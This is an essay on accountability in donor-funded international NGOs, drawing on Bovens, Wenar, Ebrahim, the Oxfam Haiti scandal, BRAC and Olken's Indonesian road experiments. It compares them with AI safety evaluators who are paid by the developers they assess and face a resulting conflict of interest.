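# Who audits the auditor? Accountability in donor-funded international NGOs and in AI evaluators paid by the developers they assess

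## What is accountability when one party pays and another is served?

An international non-governmental organisation (INGO), such as Oxfam, CARE or Save the Children, is a non-profit body, independent of government, that runs aid, development or advocacy work in several countries. Most of its money comes from donors, meaning governments, foundations and members of the public. The people it serves, often called beneficiaries in the aid literature, usually pay nothing. Suppose an INGO digs a village well and the pump breaks a year later. The villagers know at once but have no payment to withhold, while the donor could stop paying but is far away and may never hear about the pump.

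Organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the companies that build them are in a similar position to donor-funded NGOs. The company often pays for the test. The public relies on the result but cannot withdraw the payment or easily check the work. Scholars of aid have debated how to hold organisations to account under these conditions since at least the 1990s, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

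The difficulty is smaller in an ordinary market. *Accountability, Strategy, and International Non-Governmental Organizations* (Brown and Moore, 2001) points out that a customer who buys a product gives the firm both money and some evidence that the product is worth having. An INGO gets its money from donors but has to look for that evidence among the people it serves, because donations keep it running whether or not a pump it installed works.

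### A duty to explain, a judge and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation in which an "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a test strict enough to show whether a given official or agency was accountable at all.

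Bovens's definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing information is not enough, since nobody in particular has to read it or ask about it. An INGO that posts its accounts online has made accountability easier but has not yet been held to account. Consultation, such as asking villagers where they want a well, does not qualify either, because it happens before the work and accountability in Bovens's sense comes after it. The consequences can be mild, and bad publicity counts. The forum does not have to impose the penalty itself. Many public audit offices can only expose waste and recommend changes, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A body with no power of its own can therefore still contribute to accountability, provided that someone with power acts on what it finds.

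Wenar (2006), in *Accountability in International Development Aid*, divides the judge's role into three powers: setting the standard, measuring performance against it, and penalising failure. One authority may hold all three, or, as in a developed legal system, a legislature, a grand jury and a trial judge may hold one each. In aid, the powers are divided unhelpfully. The people served are often well placed to tell whether a project works, but they are too poor to penalise anyone. Donors could penalise a failing organisation, but finding out which projects have failed is very expensive for them.

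Wenar is unusually firm that more accountability is not always better. An INGO has less money for its programmes when it must spend some on proving that they work. Staff may begin to focus on satisfying the reporting requirements. In some places openness is dangerous, because an agency that reports fully on its efforts to organise poor people also informs the local interests that want to stop those efforts. Wenar would add a new check on aid organisations only where it is likely to reduce poverty enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

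People also disagree about what an organisation should have to explain. Edwards and Hulme (1996), in *Too Close For Comfort?*, separate "probity", the honest and efficient use of resources, from "performance", the effect of the work. An INGO can keep accurate accounts and still run useless projects. They also borrow an earlier writer's distinction between "functional" accountability, for resources and immediate results, and "strategic" accountability, for an organisation's effects on other organisations and its wider surroundings. For example, functional accountability covers how many wells an INGO dug, while strategic accountability covers whether the district government stopped digging wells because the INGO was doing it, which is much harder to report.

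### Upward, downward and sideways

Edwards and Hulme also distinguish between upward and downward accountability. For them, an NGO answers upwards to its trustees, donors and host governments, and downwards to the people it serves and its partners, staff and supporters. Later writers have mostly narrowed the terms, which makes them more useful for comparing aid with AI. Here, upward accountability means answering to those who supply money or legal permission, and downward accountability means answering to the people an organisation exists to serve. AbouAssi and Trent (2016), in *NGO Accountability from an NGO Perspective*, add "horizontal" accountability to other NGOs, which usually takes the form of self-regulation.

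*Accountability in practice* (Ebrahim, 2003) reviews five mechanisms that organisations use to be accountable: reports and disclosure statements, performance assessments and evaluations, participation, self-regulation, and social audits. Some are "tools", which an organisation uses at a particular moment, and others are "processes", which are broader and last longer. *Non-Governmental Organizations Self-Regulatory Mechanisms* (Ehsan, 2013), a guide for NGOs in Afghanistan, covers each of the five in useful detail.

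Reports are the most familiar tool, and donors vary widely in what they ask for. According to Ehsan, the European Commission often wanted detailed accounts of physical achievements, such as the number of irrigation canals rebuilt, while Norway's aid agency asked for a brief annual report in no set format. Most of these reports never reach the public, so they do little for downward accountability. Evaluations are another tool, and usually come near the end of a programme. They may count outputs, such as training sessions held, or try to measure outcomes, such as changes in people's income. Donors tend to prefer outputs because they can count them.

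Participation is a process that ranges from weak forms, such as an NGO holding a public meeting about a project it has already planned, to strong ones, such as a community running its own project with little NGO involvement. Self-regulation is also a process, in which NGOs agree on a code of conduct or a set of standards and undertake to follow it. A social audit combines parts of the other four. The organisation reviews its own ethical and social performance in discussion with the people affected, and an outsider verifies the result, which can cost more than a small NGO can afford.

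Ebrahim compared the five mechanisms on three dimensions: upward or downward, internal or external, and functional or strategic. NGOs and their funders had focused mostly on upward and external accountability to donors, and on short-term functional questions. Downward and internal mechanisms were less developed, as were the slower strategic processes needed for lasting social change. Ebrahim later called this narrow focus "accountability myopia".

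Self-regulation depends on peers holding one another to account, and scholars disagree about whether they can. *Placing the Normative Logics of Accountability in "Thick" Perspective* (Ebrahim, 2006) sets out the dispute between Robert Goodin and Nancy Rosenblum. Goodin thinks that non-profits with shared concerns can watch each other and damage the reputation of any that misbehave. Rosenblum replies that a network has no regulatory power to set standards, monitor or enforce. Ebrahim sides with neither, noting that there is some evidence that networks can "have teeth" but that little is known about when they do. Among aid agencies, at least, there is a reason to lean towards Rosenblum. Wenar describes a "code of silence" that discourages them from criticising each other's failed projects, and this limits how much they can damage each other's reputations.

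Edwards and Hulme describe how an organisation that answers to several parties can answer too much or too little. It may "overaccount", writing a separate report for every overseer, or "underaccount", because each overseer assumes that another is looking closely. No organisation can answer equally to everyone all the time, and they feared that the most powerful party, in practice the official aid agencies, would get most of the attention. In one of their examples, staff at ASEPADE, a Honduran NGO, kept administering a project when they might have passed control to local people, because they worried about missing standards that donors had largely set.

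They acknowledge that their evidence is limited, since much of the literature they reviewed was anecdotal and came from inside the NGO world. They found no universal link between dependence on official aid and weaker accountability, and context and the quality of the relationship mattered a great deal. But almost two decades later, in *NGOs, States, and Donors Revisited*, Banks, Hulme and Edwards (2015) still judged that most NGOs had weak roots in civil society.

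### One agent, several principals

Economists and political scientists commonly describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder knows whether the wiring behind the plaster is sound, but the homeowner does not, and the builder might save money by doing that work badly. The principal-agent problem is how to get good work from someone who knows more about the work than the person paying for it and who may want something different. The usual remedies are inspections, reports and payment terms that reward the agent when the principal gets what was promised.

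All of these assume that one party is clearly the principal. Brown and Moore think this assumption is misleading for INGOs. An INGO makes promises to donors when it asks them for money, and further promises to the people it serves and the local organisations it works with. When these parties want different things, one has to come first, and calling one of them "the principal" settles which one without an argument. Donors can claim priority because they paid, and the people served can claim it because the organisation exists for their sake. The prudent choice is to put the most powerful party first, but many INGOs exist partly to give poor people a stronger claim on the powerful, so that rule would defeat their purpose.

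In one of their cases, auditors at an INGO discovered that a local partner had padded an expense account, and they ended a large children's programme that no other partner could take over. Nobody discussed what the closure would mean for the children. The auditors probably did quite a competent job of upward accountability, because they found misuse of donors' money and stopped it, but the people with the most to lose had no part in the decision.

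Good incentives are also harder to design when there are several principals, because one may want information that another will only give in confidence. Brown and Moore mention an INGO in Asia that assesses the weaknesses of local NGOs and shares the results with those NGOs, but not with the donors who fund the assessments. The local NGOs speak more frankly when they need not worry about what a donor will think. Some donors accept this arrangement, while others refuse to fund work they cannot easily oversee, which is reasonable from their position.

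The people served may not always be the right principal. Brown and Moore note that famine victims' satisfaction with the food they receive may be a poor guide to whether hunger will fall in the long run. Bovens offers a partial way around this problem, because the forum that holds an organisation to account does not have to be its principal. Courts and professional associations, for example, hold people to account without having hired them. One can therefore ask who should be able to judge an organisation, and with what consequences, before deciding whom it works for.

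### Two comparisons for AI evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. The cases of most public concern involve frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether a determined user can get past the safeguards against such help. Some of the findings appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Many evaluators take payment from the developers they assess, and nearly all depend on developers in some way, if only for access to the model.

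An AI evaluator paid by the developer it assesses can resemble an INGO, in that one party funds it and it works for the good of another. The public is in roughly the same position as the people an INGO serves, with no payment to withdraw and no say in decisions. It is worse off in one respect. Villagers can see that a pump has broken, but an ordinary user of an AI model has almost no way to tell a careful safety test from a careless one. The public therefore mostly lacks the knowledge that Wenar finds among aid recipients.

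An AI evaluator can also resemble the consultant or certifier that an INGO hires to assess it. Wenar argues that consultants who evaluate aid projects know their next job may depend on a favourable review, and so probably report more success than there was. Wenar compares them with auditors hired by a public company's managers to check those managers' own books. The argument rests mainly on incentives, with some support from aid evaluators' accounts of pressure to report success, and it does not establish how large the bias is.

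The main difference between the two cases is that an AI evaluator assesses the developer that pays it, while an INGO's work is directed at people other than its donor. A donor who pays for vaccinations wants children vaccinated, and an honest report that the team missed half of them is disappointing news about someone else's work. A developer that pays for a test of its own model may have to delay a release or explain itself if the test goes badly. This gives the evaluator a conflict of interest, a tie that gives it a reason to reach a conclusion other than the accurate one. Donors have something at stake too. As Wenar observes, a favorable evaluation confirms that a funding government was right to approve the project. But an INGO seldom sets out to examine its donor's own conduct.

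The table compares the roles. "Failure" in the last column means failure by the organisation in the first column, such as a neglected well or an assessment that misses a serious fault. A client who can drop an assessor for careless work can also do so over an accurate but unwelcome report.

| Organisation | Who pays | Who is assessed | Who relies on the result | Who can punish failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
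| INGO running an aid programme | Donors | Nobody; the work is aid | The people served | Donors, by ending the funding; the people served, hardly at all |
| Consultant or certifier assessing an INGO | The INGO, or a donor that funds its projects | The INGO | Donors, the public and the people served | Whoever hired the assessor, by hiring someone else next time |
| Third-party AI evaluator | Often the developer | The developer | The public, customers and governments | The developer, by ending the contract or the access; the public, hardly at all |

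## How do donors hold international NGOs to account, and what do they miss?

Government aid agencies and large foundations use their power to stop paying mainly through grants. A grant is an agreement to fund particular work for a fixed period, with checks before, during and after. Procedures differ between donors, but the main steps are similar. Suppose a government agency is considering a three-year grant to an INGO to repair village wells.

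### The steps of a grant

The agency begins with due diligence, a check on whether the INGO is fit to receive the money. Officials review its registration, accounts and trustees, and its written policies on matters such as fraud and sexual abuse. They can discover that an INGO is nearly insolvent or lacks a policy it needs. They learn much less about whether staff in a distant field office follow the policies.

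The two sides then sign a contract that sets out what the INGO may spend the money on, which records it must keep and which problems it must report. The contract gives the donor a right to see documents and grounds for taking money back, but it doesn't uncover problems by itself. When something goes wrong, people at the INGO must first decide whether the incident is serious enough to report and how to describe it.

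Most large grants also come with a results framework, which is a table of planned activities and the changes they should bring about, with a measure and a target for each. For the wells, the targets might be 200 working pumps by the second year and a fall in cases of diarrhoea by the third. The framework shows the donor when the work is behind schedule, but it leaves out anything that nobody thought to measure, such as an engineer who demands favours from villagers before mending their pump.

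INGOs report to their donors at regular intervals. Agyemang, O'Dwyer, Unerman and colleagues (2017), in *Seeking 'conversations for accountability'*, collected the reports that eleven development NGOs in northern Ghana wrote for their funders. Most NGOs reported every quarter and again every year, listing the funds they had received and counts of what they had done with them, such as patients visited, pupils enrolled and women who repaid their loans on time. They also wrote longer assessments during a project and a final one at its end. An official can use reports like these to spot overspending or missed targets, but can't tell from a count of loans repaid on time whether a woman had sold her goat to make the payment.

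Auditors check whether the accounts are true by comparing a sample of payments with receipts and bank statements, and sometimes by visiting the field office. They are good at finding forged invoices, missing stock and spending outside the contract. They test what Edwards and Hulme call probity, so a pump that the INGO bought at a fair price but installed in the wrong village will usually pass the audit.

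The donor may then commission an evaluation. Sweden's aid agency wants its evaluators to establish whether an organisation has "done as good a job as possible under the circumstances", according to a manual quoted by Agyemang and colleagues. An evaluator who visits villages is the person in the process most likely to learn that the pumps have broken or that staff mistreat people. But the evaluator has to ask the right questions, villagers have to feel safe enough to answer, and the evaluator has to be willing to report what they say when the next contract may depend on pleasing the client.

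Finally, the donor decides whether to renew the grant. Refusing is its strongest sanction, and the INGO has known about it from the start. The INGO also writes most of the documents the donor will use to decide, so if it reports a failure honestly, it gives the donor evidence against renewal.

### What reaches the donor

In *Accountability myopia*, Ebrahim (2005) shares Wenar's doubt that more accountability is always better, and describes two kinds of short-sightedness. One is to treat accountability as a set of separate two-party relationships, such as those between an INGO and its donor or regulator, although they form a connected system. The other is to treat it as short-term obedience to rules, rather than as a way to help an organisation work towards longer-term social change. He is especially concerned with evaluation. Staff could learn from an evaluation of a project that went badly,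 but they have little reason to be candid if the donor will read it before deciding on their funding.

In the Ghanaian study, the funders' report forms invited fieldworkers to explain missed targets and describe the lessons they had learned, and Britain's aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DFID), had published guidance on why such lessons mattered. Yet when Agyemang and colleagues interviewed thirty fieldworkers, mostly in groups, they found themes they labelled "selective reporting", "positive story reporting", "absence of critique" and "fear of funding curtailment". In the lessons section of one report they reproduce, an NGO working with mentally ill people told its funder that its patients had benefited from gardening, that people were willing to support them, and that demand had outstripped its resources. All of this may well have been true, but it is closer to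 a request for more money than to an account of what went wrong.

The same study found that tight control from above mostly did not stifle fieldworkers' initiative, although the researchers had expected it to. The fieldworkers felt responsible to the people they served, so they met the reporting requirements and worked around them where they had to. Tight control therefore harmed the aid itself less than it harmed donors' knowledge of it. The evidence is limited because only eleven of the 31 NGOs that the researchers first approached took part, the interviews date from 2007 and 2008, and nobody interviewed the funders. Fieldworkers may also not know what their managers tell a donor in private.

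Ríos Romero, Urquía-Grande and Abril (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *NGO accountability to donors* and found much the same complaints. Donors' demands can push NGOs towards short-term results and financial measures, and increase the pressure to keep overheads low. Several of the studies they cite also link the need to show good results with less openness about failure. How much bad news goes unreported is harder to measure, because a researcher would need to know what staff had left out, and the people who know have reasons to keep quiet.

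Simply asking for fewer reports is also risky. In *Donors' influence strategies and beneficiary accountability*, Uddin and Belal (2019) recount an earlier study of a Zambian microfinance organisation (a lender to poor people) that almost collapsed when it expanded quickly under weak oversight. Its donors responded with strict reporting requirements. Senior managers passed these down to the loan officers, who then spent more time on paperwork and less on their borrowers.

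Members of the public who give small sums take no part in the grant cycle. They see appeals and perhaps an annual report, and the only way they can penalise an NGO is to stop giving. Harris (2023), in *Stakeholder Priority for Accountability in Non-Government Organisations*, surveyed and interviewed such donors and found that they thought NGOs should answer first to donors, with the people served a close second. In interviews, the donors took the wellbeing of the people served very seriously. They were also rather wary of NGOs. An INGO that puts its donors first therefore does roughly what its small donors ask, but many of them would presumably be horrified to learn that it had kept quiet about harm to the people served to keep their goodwill.

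### Donors who press INGOs to answer downwards

Uddin and Belal think that critics draw too sharp a contrast between upward and downward accountability, because a donor may choose to use its power on behalf of the people an NGO serves. They studied BRAC, an NGO from Bangladesh that works in eleven countries and employs about 100,000 people. Their article draws on 21 interviews, mostly from 2010 and 2011, and three focus groups with people who used BRAC's services.

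The terms "withholding" and "usage" come from a theory of how outsiders influence firms. In a withholding strategy, the outsider threatens to cut off something the organisation needs. In a usage strategy, the outsider keeps supplying it, with conditions. The original example was a boycott over dolphins that died in tuna nets. Consumers threatened to stop buying a company's tuna (withholding), and the company then made its foreign suppliers change their nets as a condition of continuing to sell to it (usage).

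BRAC's donors relied on conditions. A donor's specialists would go through a proposal line by line, and a donor official told the researchers that if the people served had no part in the design, the donor would ask BRAC to give them one. Donors paid for training so that villagers could take part. They also visited projects and spoke to villagers directly, which gave them at least one source of information besides what BRAC wrote. In 2001 BRAC appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints from staff and the people served, a change that a senior manager described as "donor-driven".

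Dependence on donors made all this possible, but that dependence was shrinking. In the 1980s donors supplied BRAC's whole budget, but by 2013 76% of it came from other sources, including BRAC's own businesses. Donors can respond by working through an institution that will remain after they leave. DFID, for example, paid for training at Bangladesh's microfinance regulator and helped it introduce a complaints system for borrowers.

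I would draw only tentative conclusions from the BRAC case, because most interviewees were managers, donors or regulators, who had reason to think well of arrangements they had negotiated.

One donor official was less impressed, saying that the user groups in BRAC's water programme could not yet deal with matters by themselves. Harris objects more generally that downward accountability is illusory when it runs through donors and gives the people served no power of their own. This objection is strong where everything depends on a donor's continued interest, but weaker where the donor has helped create an office that can act on a complaint without asking the donor first.

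Agyemang and colleagues report that the fieldworkers in Ghana wanted a gentler approach, which an earlier writer, Fry, calls "conversations for accountability". The funder makes a request or the fieldworker makes an offer, and they agree on a standard that the fieldworker publicly promises to meet. They also agree what contact they will need along the way, and at the end they discuss with the people served whether the fieldworker has kept the promise. The funder has to practise "committed listening", which includes hearing doubts and complaints without blaming the person who raises them. Some funders had begun to listen like this during evaluations, though the fieldworkers thought they still needed to improve a lot. Such conversations should help with honest difficulties, such as a target that made no sense in a dry year, but they offer less protection when an INGO's leaders have something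 to hide.

### Oxfam in Haiti

In January 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed more than 220,000 people and left over 1.5 million homeless. Oxfam GB, the British member of the Oxfam confederation, quickly expanded its work there and reached 1.2 million people that year. Its *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee on Sexual exploitation*, which it gave to Parliament in 2018, describes what happened next, with dates.

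On 12 July 2011 a senior employee told Oxfam GB's loss prevention team that foreign staff were regularly using prostitutes in Oxfam accommodation. There were also allegations of sexual harassment, fraud and nepotism. Before the investigators left for Haiti, a second senior employee alleged that the country director had used prostitutes in his Oxfam-funded house. The director admitted it and offered to resign. Oxfam GB allowed him a "phased and dignified exit" if he helped with the rest of the investigation, and he left on 24 August. The investigators interviewed 40 witnesses. Oxfam GB dismissed four people and three others resigned, including the country director, although its own evidence lists only two resignations among six findings of gross misconduct.

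The table, which follows Oxfam GB's evidence, sets out what it told outsiders as the investigation went on.

| Date in 2011 | Who heard from Oxfam GB | What it told them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | DFID | It was sending a team to Haiti to look into alleged misconduct |
| 18 August | DFID | The country director had resigned; the misconduct did not relate to fraud or affect funds for Haiti |
| 25 August | The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales | Nine staff had faced disciplinary procedures, and some had lost their jobs over "inappropriate sexual behaviour", bullying and intimidation; there were no allegations or evidence of abuse of beneficiaries |
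| 5 September | The public | Six staff had left after misconduct that included bullying and abuse of power |
| 5 September | DFID | Six staff had broken the code of conduct; no case involved beneficiaries or the misuse of earthquake funds |

Oxfam GB never told DFID that the misconduct was sexual, according to the ministry's letter in the International Development Committee's *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector*, the 2018 report of the MPs who oversaw British aid. DFID did know that Oxfam GB had informed the Charity Commission. If a DFID official had asked the Commission what it had heard, they would have come across the words "inappropriate sexual behaviour". But the Commission also had the assurance about beneficiaries, and it replied within four days that it had "no regulatory concerns". This looks like the underaccounting that Edwards and Hulme had warned of, with each overseer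 relying on the other.

Oxfam GB wrote in its report of 25 August 2011 that there had been no allegations of abuse of beneficiaries, but this assurance was unreliable. *Oxfam failed to act on reports its workers were raping girls* (Bulman, 2019) describes two earlier emails, dated 18 July and 20 August, from a sender who claimed to be a 13-year-old Haitian girl. The sender alleged that men who worked for Oxfam had beaten and used her, and that their boss had had sex with her 12-year-old friend. Oxfam GB suspected that the emails were not genuine and did not pass them to the police. Former trustees said that nobody had told them about the emails. By 2019 the Commission could no longer establish whether minors had been involved.

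Sean O'Neill first reported the story in *The Times* in February 2018. According to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019), somebody had leaked Oxfam GB's internal report to the newspaper. For more than six years, neither the main public donor nor the regulator had made the full facts public. In DFID's *International Development Secretary's statement to Parliament on Oxfam and safeguarding* (2018), the minister said Oxfam's leaders had misled people, "quite possibly deliberately".

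The Charity Commission reviewed more than 7,000 items of evidence and reached a more cautious conclusion in June 2019. It found no record of a cover-up, but it found that Oxfam GB's reports to donors and to the Commission had not been "as full and frank" as they should have been, and that a wish to protect its reputation and its relationships with donors had at times influenced what it disclosed. Oxfam GB's former leaders replied that they had investigated at once and publicised the dismissals, though they accepted that their efforts had been insufficient. Oxfam GB also said that its lawyers had advised against giving details in the press release. That advice may explain why the public statement was vague, but not why a donor received less information than the regulator.

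### Why the checks did not bring it out

Oxfam GB had many of the safeguards that a donor would look for in due diligence. It had published figures on allegations since 2007, adopted a policy on sexual exploitation in January 2008, and hired a safeguarding coordinator four months before the first complaint. The programme also did water, sanitation and health work for 518,000 people in 2011, so its results would have given a donor little cause for alarm. An auditor looking for stolen earthquake money would probably have missed the worst misconduct because it was not theft.

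Trustees are supposed to oversee a charity's managers on behalf of outsiders. *What can other charities learn from the Charity Commission's final Oxfam report?*, by the law firm Mills & Reeve, lists weak trustee oversight of Oxfam's investigation among the main failings, along with a lack of detail in the reports to DFID and the Commission. The people Oxfam served had few ways to complain. Oxfam GB set up its confidential whistleblowing hotline only in September 2011, after the investigation, and complaint channels have their own problems even where they exist.

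Employee complaints did work as a check, and within weeks Oxfam GB's headquarters knew a great deal. The failure came afterwards, when Oxfam GB, which had the most to lose, decided what to tell its overseers. More frequent reports to DFID would not have helped much, because Oxfam GB would have written those as well. A donor would have needed the investigation report itself, or a way to hear from staff and Haitians without going through Oxfam's managers.

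Donors do not always press for such information. The International Development Committee recalls that in 2002 researchers for the UN refugee agency and Save the Children UK recorded 67 allegations of sexual exploitation of refugee children in West Africa, implicating staff from 40 aid agencies. UN investigators followed up only a sample, according to Asmita Naik, who co-wrote the original report. Australia, Canada and New Zealand questioned the investigation at the UN in 2003, but Britain did not join them. A DFID official told Naik by email that the ministry agreed with them but thought it might be better to look forwards than backwards.

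### Who paid for the failure

The scandal led Oxfam GB to withdraw in 2018 from bidding for British government contracts, which had supplied about 8% of its income in 2016. The journalist Sophie Edwards (2019) reported in *Oxfam* that the charity also lost one in ten of its regular individual donors and planned £16 million of cuts. Penny Lawrence, the deputy chief executive, resigned almost immediately, and Mark Goldring, the chief executive, gave notice later in the year. Goldring had taken over in 2013, two years after the events. Cuts on that scale probably also affected people who relied on Oxfam's programmes and had no part in the scandal.

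The formal penalty was lighter. The Commission issued an official warning for mismanagement and ordered the trustees to submit a plan of improvements, but it banned nobody. Devex's *What does the Charity Commission's official warning mean for Oxfam?* reports about 20 official warnings and notices of warnings between 2017 and 2019, so the warning was at least unusual. Oxfam GB said it had tripled its spending on safeguarding since the scandal. Donors and the regulator seem to have held Oxfam GB to account in the end, but they used their powers only after journalists and whistleblowers supplied the information.

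The Charity Commission was also in an awkward position. It was investigating a case it had closed in 2011, and MPs and whistleblowers had criticised it along with Oxfam. An overseer that missed a problem the first time has some interest in showing that the organisation it oversees concealed it. A critic in the Directory of Social Change's *Rough Justice* credited the Commission with improvements across the charity sector, but found aspects of the inquiry "disquieting".

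### Dependence on a few funders

Oxfam GB was anxious about its donors even though British government contracts made up less than a tenth of its income. Many INGOs depend far more heavily on one government, as the American aid cuts of 2025 showed. That January, President Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid. In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the US Agency for International Development's (USAID) programmes, or about 5,200 contracts. Catholic Relief Services, which had been getting roughly half of its budget of about $1.5 billion from USAID, began laying off staff within weeks of the pause. The Norwegian Refugee Council, which received nearly a fifth of its 2024 funding from the United States, had to suspend work in many countries.

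These cuts withheld an enormous amount of money but did little to hold INGOs to account in Bovens's sense. Rubio's stated test was whether programmes served American national interests. An INGO with clean audits and working wells could lose its grant as quickly as a careless one, with little chance to explain itself first, and the people it served had even less say. The practical lesson for an INGO's managers is to find more funders, so that losing one is easier to survive. But each funder would then have less leverage, including those that, like BRAC's donors, had used it to make an INGO listen to the people it serves.

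## Can the people an aid organisation serves hold it to account?

The people an INGO serves have no funding to withdraw, and usually little else to bargain with. A family in a refugee camp could refuse its food ration, but it would go hungry and the INGO would lose very little. Often no other organisation hands out food in the same camp, so the family can't go elsewhere.

Uddin and Belal apply a theory to BRAC's donors in which a threat to withdraw something has to be credible, and can work when the person or group making it does not depend on the organisation. Aid recipients usually depend on the organisation and cannot make a credible threat. Uddin and Belal also cite a classification in which people in this position are at best "claimants", who have a moral claim on an organisation but no power to influence it.

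Complaining can also be risky. Someone who reports a storekeeper for demanding bribes may find her name missing from next month's ration list, with no way to prove why. She may keep quiet even if nobody would punish her, because she can't know that in advance.

Some managers feel accountable to the people they serve even without the threat of a penalty. For *Felt responsibility*, Chu and Luke (2021) interviewed managers of 20 NGOs that support very small businesses in Bangladesh and Indonesia. The managers treated accountability to donors as a short-term objective and accountability to the people served as the overriding one. Managers would probably say this whether or not it was true, although the fieldworkers in Ghana described their own motives in a similar way. A manager's sense of responsibility also helps least when that manager is the one at fault.

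### From a complaint to a consequence

Aid agencies have built several channels to make up for recipients' lack of power, and under the Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code for the sector, they are expected to deal with complaints. Complaint lines, which recipients phone or text, suit individual problems such as a lost ration card but leave out people without a phone. In feedback surveys, the agency approaches recipients and so hears from people who would never have called, but it also chooses the questions. *Listening is Not Enough* (2022), by Ground Truth Solutions, an organisation that surveys people caught up in crises, quotes an elderly woman in Bangui, in the Central African Republic. She complained that agencies asked what people ate and how they lived, but never what they really needed.

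At community meetings, people can discover that their neighbours have the same problem, though a local leader may do most of the talking. Social audits are a stronger check because they involve an outside verifier.

Collecting comments is often easier than acting on them. CARE put suggestion boxes in camps for displaced people in Haiti, and the boxes were soon full of clever ideas and of demands that CARE would find hard to meet, according to Global Geneva's *Aid agencies must listen to the people they are helping*.

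Suppose a storekeeper gives each family eight kilograms of rice instead of ten and sells the rest. A mother can complain only if she knows the ration is ten, knows where to complain, and believes it is safe. Whoever takes the complaint must pass it to someone other than the storekeeper or his friends, and that person needs the time to investigate and the authority to replace the storekeeper. Somebody should then tell the mother what happened, or she and her neighbours may reasonably decide not to complain next time.

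An agency can run the early steps well and still change nothing. ALNAP, a network of aid organisations, reviews the humanitarian system every few years. Its *Crisis-affected populations, accountability and dignity* (2022) found that ways for communities to impose sanctions or obtain redress "continue to elude the system". Most mechanisms ALNAP examined collected feedback but did not offer redress. Recipients could pass judgement through them, but without the consequences that Bovens includes in his definition of accountability.

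### What recipients say about being heard

For its 2022 review, ALNAP surveyed 5,487 aid recipients in six crises by text message and telephone (*Research components overview*). Only one in three said they could give feedback or complain, about the same as in 2018. This was partly because the pandemic restricted the face-to-face contact that recipients prefer. But the survey missed people without phones, who presumably find it harder to reach a complaint line, so the true figure could be lower.

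Aid agencies consult some recipients, but far fewer see anything change as a result. In ALNAP's *How aid recipients assess the humanitarian system* (2015), 33% of recipients said an agency had consulted them before its programme began. Only 19% of that group, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, said the agency had acted on what they told it. ALNAP's *Accountability & Participation* found that agencies consulted more people between 2015 and 2017 but seldom made major changes in response, and that many people came to see consultation as a "box-ticking exercise".

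ALNAP's *Presentation on SOHS event Bangladesh* reports that people whom agencies had consulted were 2.2 times more likely to say that their aid met their priority needs and 2.7 times more likely to say that it was of good quality. ALNAP presents this as evidence that engagement improves performance. It may well, but competent agencies probably both consult more and deliver better aid, and the survey can't separate the effect of consultation from that of competence.

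Ground Truth Solutions' 2022 study of ten crises, commissioned by the UN's humanitarian office, found that people felt disempowered and thought aid was not meeting their needs. Opinions varied a lot between countries. According to the notes for *Less of the same*, a Trumanitarian podcast episode with Ground Truth Solutions' head of policy, 75% of views on the fairness of formal aid in Sudan were negative. In Chad, people felt respected and able to give feedback, but they still worried that aid was doing too little to make them self-reliant. Apparently, people can have a good complaint system and still receive aid they would have designed differently.

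### Indonesian roads

Field experiments, unlike surveys, can show whether an organisation behaves better when the people it serves monitor it more closely, because researchers choose at random which communities get help monitoring it. The three experiments below concern government clinics and road projects that villages ran themselves. None tested an INGO, so they are only indirect evidence about INGOs.

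In the early 2000s an Indonesian government programme, funded by a World Bank loan, gave villages grants to surface their dirt roads. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived, or by claiming wages for work that neighbours had done for free. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared ways of discouraging such theft in 608 villages.

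Before building began, Olken told some villages that government auditors would definitely inspect the road project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. In other villages, Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the road team had to explain its spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. A third group of villages received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached, in case people were afraid to speak. A member of the research team read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

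To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors checked local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. The table gives the share of reported road spending that was missing.

| What the village received | Missing without it | Missing with it |
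|---|---|---|
| Certainty of an audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |
| Invitations and forms, delivered by neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| Invitations and forms, delivered through schools | 25.2% | 17.9% |

The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The estimate is imprecise for the road alone but firmer when Olken includes culverts and retaining walls. An audit cost about $335 per village and saved about $468 from theft. The invitations raised attendance by roughly 40%, but the average fall in missing money was small enough to be due to chance. People discussed corruption more often at these meetings but rarely acted on it, and only 3% of all the meetings ended in a serious step such as demanding the money back.

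Some successes don't show up in the averages. Invitations cut missing wages from 36.9% to 18.0% but did not reduce missing materials. Olken's explanation is free-riding. He argues that a worker who speaks up about stolen wages may get them back, whereas everyone shares the loss from a thinner road, so each person can leave the complaint to somebody else. Ignorance seems a less likely explanation, because Olken found some signs that villagers knew more about missing materials than about missing wages.

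Comment forms worked when children took them home from school, but not when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The heads seem to have favoured supporters of the project when choosing who got a form, since their forms came back with more positive comments even though more money was missing.

Villagers contributed to the audits' success because they could penalise village heads in ways the auditors could not. The auditors gathered information that villagers could not easily have obtained themselves, and they found fault in 90% of the villages they visited. But the faults were mostly in paperwork, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. Village heads had more to fear from embarrassment and from voters. The audits had their largest effect where the head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in those villages.

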